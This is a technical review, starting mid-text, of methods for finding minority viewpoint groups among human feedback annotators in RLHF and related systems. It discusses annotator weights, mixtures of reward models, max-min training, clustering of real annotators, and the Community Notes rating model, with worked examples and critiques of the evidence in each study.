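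In the first version of the paper, from January 2024, Chhan and colleagues ran a different test that did include guessers. They simulated 9 users who followed the true reward with some noise, 3 who answered at random and 3 who followed the opposite of the true reward. The weights formed three distinct clusters. But a minority that wants the opposite of the majority in every comparison is the easiest kind to tell from guessers, because its members' weights are as far below zero as their consistency allows. Neither version of the paper tests guessers together with a minority that disagrees with the majority in only some comparisons.

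### The crowd of 150

For the automatic version of the test, Chhan and colleagues enlarged the crowd to 150 users, 110 who cared about speed and 40 who cared about height. They fitted Gaussian mixtures to the weights and used BIC to choose the number of groups. With the agent from 25,000 steps, BIC indicated two groups, and the mixture separated the users in a way they call fairly reliable. (With an agent from 100,000 steps, it indicated only one.)

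They then ran SML again within each of the two inferred groups, so that neither group's answers affected the other's labels. Measured against each group's own reward, the resulting labels had an error of about 1% for the minority and 0% for the majority. If this test also used 100 comparisons, an error of 1% is a single comparison.

These low error rates are partly due to group size, because large groups cancel out much of the random error. If 40 people each make independent errors 30% of the time, their majority vote is wrong only about 0.4% of the time, and with 110 people it is almost never wrong. Placing a few users in the wrong group would also change the result very little. The low error rates therefore show that the inferred groups were mostly right, but not that the mixture assigned every user correctly.

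Chhan and colleagues don't state how often users made errors in the hopper test. In their walking-robot experiment, users mostly erred 15% to 40% of the time. The error rate matters for judging the hopper result because, if users made no errors, everyone in a group would give identical answers, and separating the groups would be trivial whenever the two rewards ranked enough pairs differently.

Chhan and colleagues suggest that a reward model trained on the re-aggregated labels would be practically identical to one trained on perfect labels. They did not train such models, so they have not tested whether an agent would learn to jump using the inferred minority's labels.

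### What the experiment leaves open

The agents in the hopper test learned from the average of the two true rewards, which a developer looking for an unknown minority wouldn't have. In the actual Crowd-PrefRL loop, the agent would learn from labels that mostly reflect the majority's preference for speed. The minority's answers might then not stand out, either because the agent's runs vary too little in height or because their height tracks their speed too closely. Chhan and colleagues did not test this, since they ran detection only on fixed checkpoints.

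The comparisons also differed. In the loop, Crowd-PrefRL selects pairs of short clips on which several reward models disagree, whereas the hopper users compared pairs sampled from the 100 recorded runs. The pairs on which reward models disagree might be the ones that divide the crowd, or they might be close calls where everyone is unsure. The experiment provides no evidence either way.

Every user also has to answer every comparison. Chhan and colleagues list this as a limitation and leave sparse feedback to future work. With 150 users, a set of 100 comparisons requires 15,000 answers for a single checkpoint. PRISM could not support this design because it has only one annotator per prompt.

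They also assume that more than half of the crowd follows one shared reward. A developer cannot confirm this from the weights, since a smaller but more consistent group can dominate them. The minority made up about 27% of each hopper crowd, so the results provide little evidence about a minority of 5%.

The users were simulated, and Chhan and colleagues name a study with human subjects as future work in both versions of the paper. Simulated users who care only about speed or only about height differ in one fixed way, whereas real people may want some of both and may weigh the two differently from one clip to the next. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024) compares simulated labels with those of a human crowd on three simulated-robot tasks (standing, walking and running), and finds that the simulated labels are a good substitute only in some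 circumstances.

### Why beating the majority vote is a separate result

In the walking-robot experiment, SML made fewer errors than a majority vote in about 90% of simulated crowds. Its labels were also more accurate than those of the best individual user in nearly all of the crowds.

Every user in these crowds judged the clips by the same reward. They differed in how strongly their answers depended on the reward (β between 0.1 and 10), how often they made accidental mistakes (up to 20% of the time) and how much they favoured the end of a clip over its beginning. At the most extreme setting, the first step of a 50-step clip counted about 37% as much as the last. This bias comes closest to a difference in taste, but it only changes how a user adds up the same reward.

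The 90% is therefore evidence that SML can give less weight to careless users. It isn't evidence that SML can find a minority, because these crowds had none, or that it serves one, because the measure of success was agreement with the shared reward.

Chhan and colleagues also trained agents with a crowd in which SML and the majority vote had similar error rates. With that crowd, the agents' rewards were generally closer together than with the crowd where SML had a clear advantage. The published curves average 6 of 10 runs, leaving out the two best and two worst, so they understate how much individual runs varied.

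### Signed trust without repeated answers

A later method removes the requirement that everyone answer the same comparisons. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, fit one reward model to all annotators together with a trust value, α, for each. The trust value multiplies the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, as the reliability parameter β does, but it can be negative:

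P(annotator k prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_k × (r(A) − r(B))))

An annotator who usually agrees with the current reward model gets a positive α, one whose answers are unrelated to it gets an α that tends towards zero, and one who consistently disagrees gets a negative α. Two annotators can answer entirely different questions, as long as the data include annotator identifiers.

Like annotator weights, trust values have an ambiguous sign. Reversing every score and every α leaves the predicted choices unchanged, but an agent trained on the reversed scores would learn the opposite behaviour. Hosseini and colleagues also rely on a majority to choose the sign. They start all scores at zero and give every annotator equal influence, so the larger side determines which way the scores first move. In their synthetic experiments, this gave the correct sign in about 99% of the settings with a reliable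 majority.

A developer could in principle fit a mixture to the trust values, as Chhan and colleagues did to the weights. Hosseini and colleagues instead treat annotators with negative trust as adversaries and reverse their answers to get more information about the one shared reward. If some of these annotators are ordinary users who want something else, the method will find them but then train the agent on the opposite of what they chose.

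## Fitting several reward models at once by expectation-maximization

An annotator weight or trust value measures only how far someone sides with the dominant pattern. Two minorities that depart from it in different ways, one wanting shorter answers and the other more formal ones, can end up with the same value. A mixture of reward models avoids this by replacing the weights with a separate reward model for each viewpoint group. The developer assumes there are K groups, assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their answers, retrains each model on the answers of its assigned annotators, and repeats the last two steps. A Gaussian mixture is fitted with the same alternation, using bell curves instead of reward models. As with trust values, annotators need identifiers but don't have to judge the same comparisons.

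### One round of the algorithm

MaxMin-RLHF, the 2024 method of Chakraborty and colleagues, is an early version that later work often uses as a point of comparison. Its clustering part works as follows:

1. Start with K reward models, r_1 to r_K.
2. For each annotator and each model k, multiply together the Bradley-Terry probabilities that the model gives to the annotator's actual choices. Call the product L_k.
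3. Assign the annotator to the model with the largest L_k.
4. Retrain each model on the comparisons made by its own annotators.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the results settle.

Suppose K is 2 and an annotator has made five comparisons. The table shows the probability of each of the annotator's choices under each model.

| Comparison | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
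| 3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Product | 0.040 | 0.101 |

Each model predicts two of the choices better than the other does, but Model 2's margins are wider. Model 2's product is 2.5 times Model 1's, so the annotator joins group 2, and Model 2 trains on all five answers in the next round.

### Hard and soft assignment

Hard assignment places each annotator in exactly one group. Soft assignment gives each annotator a probability of belonging to each group. The calculation is the same as in the Gaussian mixture, with L_k in place of the height of the group's curve, so it also accounts for each group's estimated share of the crowd.

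If the two groups have equal shares of the crowd, the annotator in the example has a 71% probability of belonging to group 2. If group 2 makes up only 20% of the crowd, the probability falls to 38%. In that case, each of the annotator's five answers counts in the next round as 0.38 of an answer for Model 2 and 0.62 for Model 1. The hard rule in MaxMin-RLHF does not use the shares and puts the annotator in group 2 in both cases.

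Hard assignment counts an annotator entirely in one group even when the probability of membership is only 71%. Some majority annotators whose errors happen to resemble the minority's preferences will end up in the minority's group, and some minority annotators will end up in the majority's. Each model then learns from people selected partly for their errors. Soft assignment is more cautious, but it puts small groups at a disadvantage because minority members who have answered few questions count mostly towards the majority's model. Collecting more answers from each annotator solves this. If the annotator made 25 comparisons with the same pattern, the ratio of the products would be 2.5 to the fifth power, or about 98, and the probability of group 2 would be 96% even if that group had only a 20% share.

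Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, use soft assignment but replace the reward models with K policies trained by direct preference optimization. Their method, EM-DPO, replaces the reward score with a constant times the logarithm of the ratio between policy k's probability of producing an output and the starting model's. The rest of the cycle is the same, except that each round also updates each group's share by averaging the annotators' probabilities of belonging to it. Memory use grows in proportion to K because each group needs its own language model.

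### Tests of the clustering

Chakraborty and colleagues tested their clustering on 60 users simulated by GPT-4, 30 from each of two groups. They repeated the test for three pairs of groups with opposite instructions about responses: elementary-level or PhD-level, concise or very informative, and friendly or unfriendly. The algorithm had placed all users correctly after the fourth iteration, and the researchers report similar results for all three pairs.

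This is an easy test. Everyone in a group follows the same one-sentence instruction, the two groups' instructions are opposed, and the groups are equal in size. The paper's ratios from 2:1 to 10:1 apply only to the single reward model. Its GPT-2 experiment with film reviews had an 80/20 split, but the paper reports no clustering accuracy for it. The perfect score therefore provides no evidence about whether the algorithm can find a small minority.

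Chidambaram and colleagues used less equal groups. They simulated 1,500 users, each answering 32 opinion-poll questions, and drew every answer from the real distribution of answers in the user's country. They did not give EM-DPO the users' countries. The table shows how often the best resulting policy for each country ranked the chosen answer above the rejected one.

| Country | Share of users | One policy for everyone | EM-DPO | Separate policies, countries known |
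|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 15% | 68.1% | 71.0% | 70.3% |
| Indonesia | 20% | 73.2% | 71.5% | 74.0% |
| Mexico | 30% | 75.4% | 74.7% | 73.8% |
| Pakistan | 35% | 75.4% | 76.7% | 77.9% |

The smallest group gained the most accuracy, but two of the four groups lost accuracy. The paper's settings list 256 evaluation examples. If each accuracy figure was measured on that many, its standard error is nearly 3 percentage points, and none of these differences is clear. Even knowing the countries helped little, so clustering has little room to improve results on this dataset.

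EM-DPO did better on another measure, the reward margin, which is how much more strongly a policy favours the chosen answer than the starting model does. Its margins were higher than a single policy's in all four countries, and higher than those of the policies trained with known countries. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that the method may have found structure within countries. That seems unlikely here, since simulated users from one country differ only by chance. The policies may instead have moved further from the starting model, which widens the margins without improving the ranking. The published results don't include the share of users that EM-DPO grouped with others from their own country.

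*Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha, 2026) is a small study with real people. It used 21 paid workers' comparisons of Reddit post summaries. The model learned an embedding (a list of 8 or 16 numbers) for each worker along with the reward scores. The researchers then split the workers into two groups by the similarity of their 16-number embeddings and trained a reward model for each group. The pooled model correctly predicted 52.1% of held-out choices, compared with 53.2% and 52.7% for the group models.

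Shashidhar and colleagues call this work preliminary, and the evidence for two viewpoint groups is weak. All three models barely beat a coin flip, the gain is about one percentage point at most, and there is no comparison with a random split of the same workers. The researchers also point to pairs of workers with very similar 8-number embeddings, the closest with a correlation of 0.80. But 21 workers form 210 pairs, and if the embeddings were random, about one pair would reach a cosine similarity of 0.80 on average.

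### How a mixture can miss a small group

The number of groups, K, is fixed before fitting. If K is too low, a minority can disappear even when its members are consistent and have answered many questions. Suppose the two outputs differ only in politeness in half of the comparisons and only in length in the other half. Most annotators choose the more polite output 90% of the time, while a minority chooses the blunter one 90% of the time. Separately, half of each group mildly prefers short outputs, choosing them 70% of the time, and the other half chooses long outputs 70% of the time.

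With K = 2, the mixture can split people by politeness or by length, and the better split is the one that makes their answers more probable. The table shows each split's average gain in log-probability over a single pooled model, per comparison of the relevant kind, assuming there are enough answers to sort everyone correctly.

| Minority's share | Gain from splitting by politeness | Gain from splitting by length |
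|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.146 | 0.082 |
| 5% | 0.080 | 0.082 |
| 3% | 0.050 | 0.082 |

When the minority makes up 10% of annotators, the best split into two groups separates them from the rest. At 5% and below, splitting on a mild difference across all annotators improves the fit more than splitting on a strong difference that affects only a few. Both reward models then learn to prefer politeness, and half of the minority ends up in each group. Allowing a third group helps, but collecting more answers doesn't.

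The same example shows why the starting point matters. Suppose the minority makes up 10% of the crowd, but the first assignment divides people by their preferences about length. Both models then make the same predictions about politeness, so the politeness comparisons have no effect on the next assignment. People are sorted by length preference again, and the algorithm stops at a split that fits worse than the best one. Trying several starting points takes more computation here than with bell curves, because each run trains K models repeatedly.

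Starting with identical models is no better. The published form of EM-DPO begins with K identical copies of one model and equal group shares. The copies predict every answer equally well, so each annotator is assigned the same probability of belonging to each group, and all the copies receive the same training. They would never separate except through random variation in training. In their experiments, Chidambaram and colleagues start from a rough grouping made with K-means, a simple clustering method, and list sensitivity to the starting point as a limitation.

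The Bayesian information criterion, which was used to choose the number of bell curves for annotator weights, is no help in choosing K here because, applied literally, it would always favor one group. The opinion-poll experiment had 48,000 comparisons, and each policy had about 7 billion parameters. Even a perfect predictor would improve the log-likelihood by only 33,000 over coin-flipping, while adding a second policy would increase the penalty by tens of billions.

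Chidambaram and colleagues instead try several values of K and compare the policies on new answers from a small, diverse set of users. The reward margins peaked or flattened at K = 4 on both datasets, although they had built one from only three types of user. The procedure also requires validation users from every group. They could ensure this because they had simulated the groups, but a developer looking for an unknown minority can't be sure that the validation set includes any of its members.

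Using too many groups can also make results worse. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) ran the MaxMin-RLHF clustering on feedback from simulated users to recover the population's average preferences. The users were based on survey answers from 200 real Americans, and each simulated user made five comparisons. Two reward models did better than one pooled model, but results got worse with three and five. Aouad and colleagues suggest this may be because each model had less data or because the algorithm settled on a bad solution. With five answers per person, many assignments must also have been as uncertain as the one in the worked example.

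The proposed method, which changes the training loss and needs no identifiers, beat all the mixtures. It can't find a minority, because it estimates the population average. The experiment also doesn't measure how well the mixtures recovered groups, since each of the 200 people had their own preferences and the data had no planted groups.

### A leak between the groups

A model trained on only a few annotators can easily fit their mistakes. It then predicts everyone else badly, including people who share those annotators' viewpoint, so the next round may not assign those people to the group. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a "leak" in PREC, its method for robots. Each user's answers get full weight in training their own group's model and 5% weight in training every other model.

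The leak makes small groups' models more stable but also pulls them towards the majority. For a group of 3 in a crowd of 30, the 27 outsiders have a combined weight of 27 × 0.05 = 1.35 users, or 31% of the total. If a group makes up less than about 4.8% of the crowd, outsiders influence its model more than its own members do. For a group of 2%, outsiders have 71% of the weight. A developer looking for very small minorities would therefore need a smaller leak.

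PREC also splits each reward model into two parts. The first is an encoder, shared by all groups, that turns the robot's state and action into a list of features. The encoder learns from unlabelled movement data by predicting how the robot's state will change, so mistaken labels cannot affect it. The second part is small, turns the features into a reward, and differs between groups.

Kim and colleagues tested the clustering with 30 scripted users and four simulated walking robots. Each user labelled 50 short clips as good or bad, according to a personal mix of three criteria such as stability and energy efficiency. The assignment step works the same way for these single-clip ratings as for comparisons. The researchers evaluated the groups with the silhouette score, which approaches 1 when users' true preferences are much closer to those of their own group than to those of the nearest other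 group.

| Number of groups | PREC | Best of five other methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.27 |

One of the other methods assigned users to groups at random, and the rest summarised each user separately and then clustered the summaries. PREC's advantage grew with the number of groups, which supports letting users with similar preferences share data from the start. But the score measures how alike the members of each group are, so a method can score well even if it places a few unusual users in the wrong group.

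They then trained a policy for each group and measured how satisfied the worst-off 30% of users were with the policy they received. The leak raised this figure from 0.364 to 0.481 for one robot and by 0.01 to 0.03 for the other three. It therefore helped the least satisfied users in these crowds, though they may not have been a minority with a shared viewpoint. Kim and colleagues leave tests with real people to future work.

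In their setting, fixing K in advance is partly an advantage. Someone may have to validate every policy before a device such as a powered exoskeleton reaches patients, so a company can choose K based on how many it can afford to check.

### Placing annotators in a space instead of a group

Chidambaram and colleagues concede that real preferences most likely lie on a continuous spectrum, and treat discrete types as an approximation. Other methods don't assign each annotator to a single group. Variational preference learning (VPL), which Poddar, Wan and colleagues introduced in 2024, represents each annotator as a point in a space of preferences. One part of the model estimates that point, and the uncertainty of the estimate, from the annotator's answers. A single reward model then takes the point and the output to be scored as input. PAL, also from 2024, keeps a few prototypes but describes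 each person as a blend of them, for example 70% of one and 30% of another.

Such methods don't force a boundary onto preferences that vary smoothly, as preferences seemed to in the five-country survey by Zhang, Milli and colleagues. But they also don't sort annotators into groups, so a developer has to define what counts as a minority. It could be a small cluster of points away from the main one, or everyone beyond some distance from the centre, and these definitions can give different results. Ten people who are each unusual in a different way are all far from the centre, but they share no viewpoint and so aren't a minority in the sense used here. To find a minority in that sense, a developer still has to cluster the points, which brings back the problem of choosing the number of groups.

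Estimating a point for each person also requires more answers from that person. VPL assumes that annotators lie near the centre unless their answers show otherwise, so someone with unusual preferences who has answered only a few questions will look ordinary. In the robot experiments, with 50 or 100 labels per user, Kim and colleagues found that users were generally less satisfied under VPL than under PREC, which they attribute to unreliable estimates of the individual points. They had to make their own adaptation of VPL from language models to robots, so the comparison may understate how well VPL can perform.

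### Training for the worst-off group

After fitting several reward models, a developer can train a separate policy for each group, as Kim and colleagues do, or look for one policy that serves all of them. Averaging the reward models in proportion to group size would again favour the majority. Chakraborty and colleagues instead follow the egalitarian rule from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, and maximise the satisfaction of the least satisfied group:

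maximise over policies: (the smallest, over groups k, of the policy's average reward under r_k) − τ × (distance from the starting model)

In each round of training, the algorithm calculates the current policy's average reward under every reward model, picks the group with the lowest average, and updates the policy to raise it. If another group then becomes the worst off, the next round updates the policy for that group.

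Suppose the policy can give three kinds of answer, and the two groups score them as follows:

| Answer | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 2 | 0 |
| Short | 0 | 2 |
| Summary first, then details | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The average reward weighted by group size is 1.6 for the detailed answer and 1.5 for the summary with details, so ordinary training favours the first. The max-min objective (ignoring the penalty) favours the second, which lowers the majority's reward by 0.5 and raises the minority's by 1.5. If only the detailed and short answers were available, the max-min policy would produce each half the time. Group size has no effect on the result, so a group of 2% counts as much as one of 80%, and so does a group that exists only because of a clustering error.

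In the test judged by GPT-4, the max-min policy beat the untrained starting model on 57.5% of prompts by the elementary-level group's standard and on 60% by the PhD-level group's. The policy from a single reward model trained on equal groups won 56% and 52%. For the other two pairs of groups, the gains over the single model were between 0.8 and 2.9 percentage points. All six differences favour max-min training, but with only 50 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. The two reward models appear to have been trained on equal groups, so the single-model policies trained on unequal groups would not be a fair comparison.

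Under this objective, which group counts as worst off also depends partly on the arbitrary zero point of each group's scores. Only score differences affect choices, so adding 1 to every score in the minority's column above would leave all predicted choices the same. But it would make the minority look better off and change the best policy from always giving the summary with details to giving the detailed answer half the time.

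Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by minimising the largest regret. A group's regret is the average reward it would get from its own best policy minus the reward it gets from the shared one, so any constant added to the group's rewards cancels out. In the example, the summary with details has a regret of 0.5 for both groups wherever the zero points lie. In the opinion-poll experiment, the largest regret of any group was 3.18 with a single ordinary policy and 1.73 with their approach. Regret still depends on how consistently people answer. If a group answers erratically, its scores lie closer together, which makes its losses look smaller than they are.

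*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) makes the more serious claim that max-min training performs poorly when the worst-off group is a minority, the case it seems designed for. This is plausible because the minority's reward model learns from less data. If groups are split 10:1 and everyone answers equally often, it gets one eleventh of the comparisons. It is therefore likely to be the least accurate model, and whenever the minority is worst off, the policy trains against it and can learn to exploit its errors. Chakraborty and colleagues' results don't contradict the claim, because their only max-min test with a minority used a preference for short texts, which is very easy to learn.

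*SharedRep-RLHF* proposes learning features common to all groups, so that the minority's model doesn't have to learn everything from the minority's own answers. PREC's shared encoder serves a similar purpose. When Kim and colleagues replaced it with an ordinary one, the satisfaction of the worst-off 30% fell for all four robots, for example from 0.585 to 0.510 for the hopping robot. This supports sharing features when data are scarce, although PREC trains one policy per group and doesn't use the max-min objective.

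## Groups found among real annotators

Researchers who simulate annotators know which group each one belongs to and can check the inferred groups against the true ones. Real annotators' groups are unknown, so researchers need other evidence of what the members of each inferred group have in common. Most of this work uses text labelling, in which people label one text at a time, for example as sexist or not sexist. A label depends partly on how readily the annotator says yes, which makes it harder to tell whether two groups hold different views.

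### Grouping people who agree with each other

A direct approach is to measure how often each pair of annotators agrees and group those who agree often. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Belay, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech.

For most labels they measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

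kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two annotators who each call 20% of texts hateful would agree on 68% of them by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). If they actually agree on 84%, kappa is 0.5. Subtracting kappa from 1 gives the distance between them. K-means divides the annotators into a chosen number of groups so that each person is close to their group's average. Each group's label for a text is the majority vote of its members. A model learns to predict every group's labels, and its final answer is a vote across the groups.

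Belay and colleagues set the number of groups to the smallest number of annotators on any text, usually three, rather than inferring it from the data. Their results therefore can't show whether a dataset contains one viewpoint or several. In 25 of the 40 datasets, the number of groups equals the total number of annotators, so each person becomes a group.

The table shows average macro-F1 scores for the other 15 datasets, calculated from the published results. Macro-F1 gives rare labels the same weight as common ones. The model in the first column of scores learns only the majority label. The models in the last two columns share most of their parameters across annotators or groups but have a separate output for each.

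| Datasets | Trained on majority vote | One output per annotator | One output per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 52.7 | 57.2 | 64.1 |
| Without two failed baselines | 56.9 | 61.5 | 64.3 |

The second row leaves out sentiment in Nigerian Pidgin and Mozambican Portuguese, where the majority-vote model scored 23.5 and 26.5. Always giving the most common label would score about the same, so that model had probably learned nothing useful. Without these two datasets, the advantage of groups over separate annotators falls from 6.9 points to 2.8. (The paper gives the Yoruba sentiment baseline as both 51.9 and 21.9. The table uses 51.9, and the lower figure would suggest another failed baseline.)

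The remaining gain is weak evidence of shared viewpoints. Some annotators labelled very few texts, and any grouping, even a random one, would give each output more data to learn from. The test labels were also majority votes, so a model would lose points for reproducing a minority's answers. The datasets identify annotators only by anonymous codes, and nobody checked what the members of a group had in common.

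Kappa also doesn't distinguish disagreement about which texts are more hateful from disagreement about where to draw the line. If two people would rank a set of texts identically by hatefulness, but one calls the top 20% hateful and the other the top 60%, they agree on 60% of the texts. Chance agreement is 44%, so kappa is only 0.29. The method might put them in different groups even though they differ only in where they draw the line.

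### Is a readiness to say yes a viewpoint?

Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, found groups that differ mainly in this way. They used English and Spanish tweets from the EXIST 2024 dataset, each of which six people had labelled as sexist or not. They described every annotator by three numbers: how often the person said yes, how often they agreed with the majority of the six, and the entropy of their answers, which is highest for an even split between yes and no. Entropy depends only on the yes rate, so these are really two pieces of information. K-means then produced three clusters in each language:

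| Cluster | Annotators | Average yes rate | Agreement with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| English 1 | 75 | 0.22 | 86.5% |
| English 2 | 224 | 0.44 | 86.8% |
| English 3 | 49 | 0.64 | 72.4% |
| Spanish 1 | 67 | 0.27 | 78.3% |
| Spanish 2 | 234 | 0.47 | 86.7% |
| Spanish 3 | 89 | 0.68 | 83.6% |

The yes rate alone explains most of the low agreement in English cluster 3, so the low agreement is weaker evidence of a dissenting view than it appears. The majority label was yes for about 39% of the English test tweets. An annotator who says yes to 64% of them can agree with the majority on at most about three quarters of the tweets, even if they rank the tweets exactly as everyone else does.

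A lower threshold can reflect a real viewpoint. If a minority consistently considers mild jokes sexist, a moderation system that follows the majority will leave up posts that the minority would remove. But a high yes rate can also come from a different reading of the instructions, a habit of answering yes when unsure, or careless clicking. One way to find out would be to check which tweets receive the extra yes answers, which the three numbers don't show. If those tweets are mostly of one kind, such as jokes or comments about appearance, the annotators probably disagree about what counts as sexism.

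If annotators differ only in their threshold for saying yes, that difference disappears in preference feedback that asks them to compare outputs. Two people who rank tweets identically will always choose the same tweet as the more sexist of two, however differently they label single tweets. Groups based on yes rates are therefore weak evidence of whether the same people would disagree when comparing outputs.

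The yes rate also depends on which tweets a person saw. The English annotators worked in 58 groups of six, and each group labelled about 57 tweets that no other group saw. If one batch contained few sexist tweets, all six people who labelled it would have low yes rates. This seems to have happened at least once, since the published counts include 57 tweets whose six annotators all belonged to cluster 1. That cluster contains 22% of the annotators, so if membership were unrelated to the batch, the chance of even one such group among the 58 would be about 0.6%.

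The study's next stage also suggests that the clusters differ mostly in threshold. Mohammadi and colleagues trained a language model for each cluster to imitate its labels, and the English models' yes rates came within about 1 percentage point of their clusters'. They then trained the models further with direct preference optimization, using only tweets on which the clusters disagreed. The yes rate fell to 1.5% for the cluster 1 model and rose to 95.3% for the cluster 3 model. Each model had learned to give nearly the same answer to every tweet, which is an easy way to fit disagreements that mostly run in one direction. Adding tweets on which the clusters agreed brought the yes rates back to 22.8% for cluster 1 and 55.0% for cluster 3.

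### What the silhouette score can show

Mohammadi and colleagues chose the number of English clusters by the silhouette score, which Kim and colleagues also used to evaluate their groups of robot users. For each annotator, let a be the average distance to the other members of their cluster and b the average distance to the members of the nearest other cluster. The annotator's score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

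and the clustering's score is the average over all annotators. If a is 0.05 and b is 0.20, the annotator scores 0.75. A score near 0 means that the person lies on the border between two clusters, and a negative score means that they are closer to the other cluster than to their own.

Three clusters gave the best score for English, 0.43. For Spanish, two clusters scored 0.465 and three scored 0.349, but Mohammadi and colleagues still used three. With two, yes rates within one cluster would have ranged from 7% to 89%, and no single model could have imitated everyone in it. With three, the average gap between a person's yes rate and their cluster's fell from 0.099 to 0.059. Four clusters scored 0.355, slightly better than three, but two of them had almost the same yes rate. These are sensible reasons to choose three clusters when the goal is to build distinct models, but they aren't evidence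 that Spanish annotators hold three viewpoints.

A high silhouette score doesn't show that there are any groups. If people's positions were spread evenly along a line, cutting the line in half would give a score of 0.63, above the 0.5 that researchers often take as the mark of reasonable clusters. Data with more dimensions usually score lower, so checking for real groups in the sexism data would require comparing the clusters' score with that of ungrouped data that have the same features. Unlike the Bayesian information criterion, the silhouette score also can't be used to select a single group, because calculating b requires a neighbouring cluster.

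The silhouette score can also be low when the groups are real. Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging*, simulated 60 raters, 20 of whom preferred concise responses, 20 detailed ones and 20 technical ones. The best clustering had a silhouette score of only 0.199, but it matched the true groups much better than random assignment would. Its adjusted Rand index was 0.443, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and random assignment scores about 0.

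Gopinadh and colleagues used embeddings of each text's meaning rather than agreement between raters. They first describe clustering the comparisons, which would group texts and could put one person's answers in several groups. Later they describe averaging the embeddings of each rater's preferred responses, which would group people. In either case, the clusters depend on what the texts are about as well as on what people like, so two raters who both prefer concise answers can look different if they saw different prompts. This may explain the low score.

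### Groups of judgements instead of people

An earlier study, *Voices in a Crowd* (Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas, 2024), deliberately clustered single judgements. The researchers trained models to predict how a given annotator would label a given text. The models received the text and a code identifying the annotator, but nothing about the person's politics or education. For each pair of text and annotator, the researchers took the model's internal representation just before its prediction, compressed it to two numbers and clustered the results. One person's judgements could therefore fall into several of these clusters, which the researchers call voices.

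In one dataset, 784 people judged whether news sentences were biased, and in another, 398 people agreed or disagreed with statements about global warming. Both datasets recorded political leaning and education, which the researchers compared with the clusters after forming them. They called a cluster prototypical if, for example, its mix of political leanings differed enough from the whole dataset's, with the threshold set at 10%. In the best setup, 7 of the 19 media-bias clusters (36.8%) were politically prototypical, as were about 40% of the 15 global-warming clusters. The figures for education were about 20% on both datasets.

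Some clusters looked like recognisable minorities. In one global-warming cluster, 60% of the judgements came from a political group that made up 21% of the dataset. Another contained a large share of Republicans with higher degrees, who tended to agree with technical statements that others marked as neutral. But one of the media-bias clusters that Vitsakis and colleagues present as a minority voice contains the same sentence twice, labelled biased once and unbiased once.

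The clusters may also partly reflect who the individual annotators are. Vitsakis and colleagues acknowledge that the annotator codes gave the models an easy signal to learn, and in some setups they found that clusters formed mainly around these codes or around similar sentences. A cluster built from a few people's judgements can have an unusual political mix by chance. If 20 people each supplied an equal share of a cluster's judgements, the share from left-leaning people would differ from the dataset's 44% by at least 10 percentage points more than a third of the time. A comparison with random sets of annotators would show how many of the prototypical clusters reflect politics.

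These results also show that a higher silhouette score does not mean that clusters capture viewpoints better. On the global-warming data, one setup scored 0.61, higher than the best setup's 0.54, but none of its 17 clusters was prototypical in politics or education.

### Separating leniency from viewpoint in Community Notes

On Community Notes, the fact-checking system of the social network X, users write notes that correct misleading posts, and other users rate the notes as helpful or not. The system is designed to publish notes that people with different viewpoints find helpful, so it has to infer each rater's viewpoint from the ratings alone. It has a separate term for how readily a rater marks notes as helpful.

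Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch* (the system's original name), predict the rating that user u gives to note n as

r̂_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, i_u is the user's leniency, and i_n is how helpful the note seems after accounting for leniency and viewpoint. The factors f_u and f_n describe the viewpoints of the user and the note. In the version that X runs, each factor is a single number. Their product raises the predicted rating if the factors have the same sign and lowers it if the signs differ.

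Suppose a note has a factor of 0.5. Its predicted rating is then 0.4 higher for a user with a factor of +0.4 than for an equally lenient user with a factor of −0.4. If both users rate the note as helpful anyway, their viewpoints can't explain the agreement, and the model has to raise i_n. X publishes notes largely on the basis of i_n, so a note that only one side rates as helpful doesn't qualify. A user who rates every note as helpful gets a high i_u rather than an unusual f_u.

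Users don't have to rate the same notes, but there must be some overlap. In the first 45 weeks, 7,544 raters gave an average of about 21 ratings each. In the sexism data, no annotator or tweet connects one group of six to another, so reversing the sign of every factor in one group would leave that group's predictions unchanged. The ratings alone would therefore not be enough to tell whether a positive factor meant the same thing in two groups.

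Modelling leniency separately doesn't remove all of its effects. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) finds in simulations that the algorithm suppresses more of the helpful notes when raters vary more in leniency.

There is good evidence that the viewpoint factor tracks politics. Wojcik and colleagues surveyed representative samples of Twitter users and found that people of different political affiliations considered the selected notes helpful, and more helpful than those chosen by a simple supermajority. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), as described in *Two Fault Lines* (Andreou and Sirivianos, 2026), tested the link more directly by comparing the factor with external measures of ideology in 13 countries, and found that it lined up with the left-right scale. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) sorts raters into left (below −0.15), neutral and right (above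 0.15). These cut-offs are a convention, because the model places raters on a continuous scale and doesn't divide them into groups.

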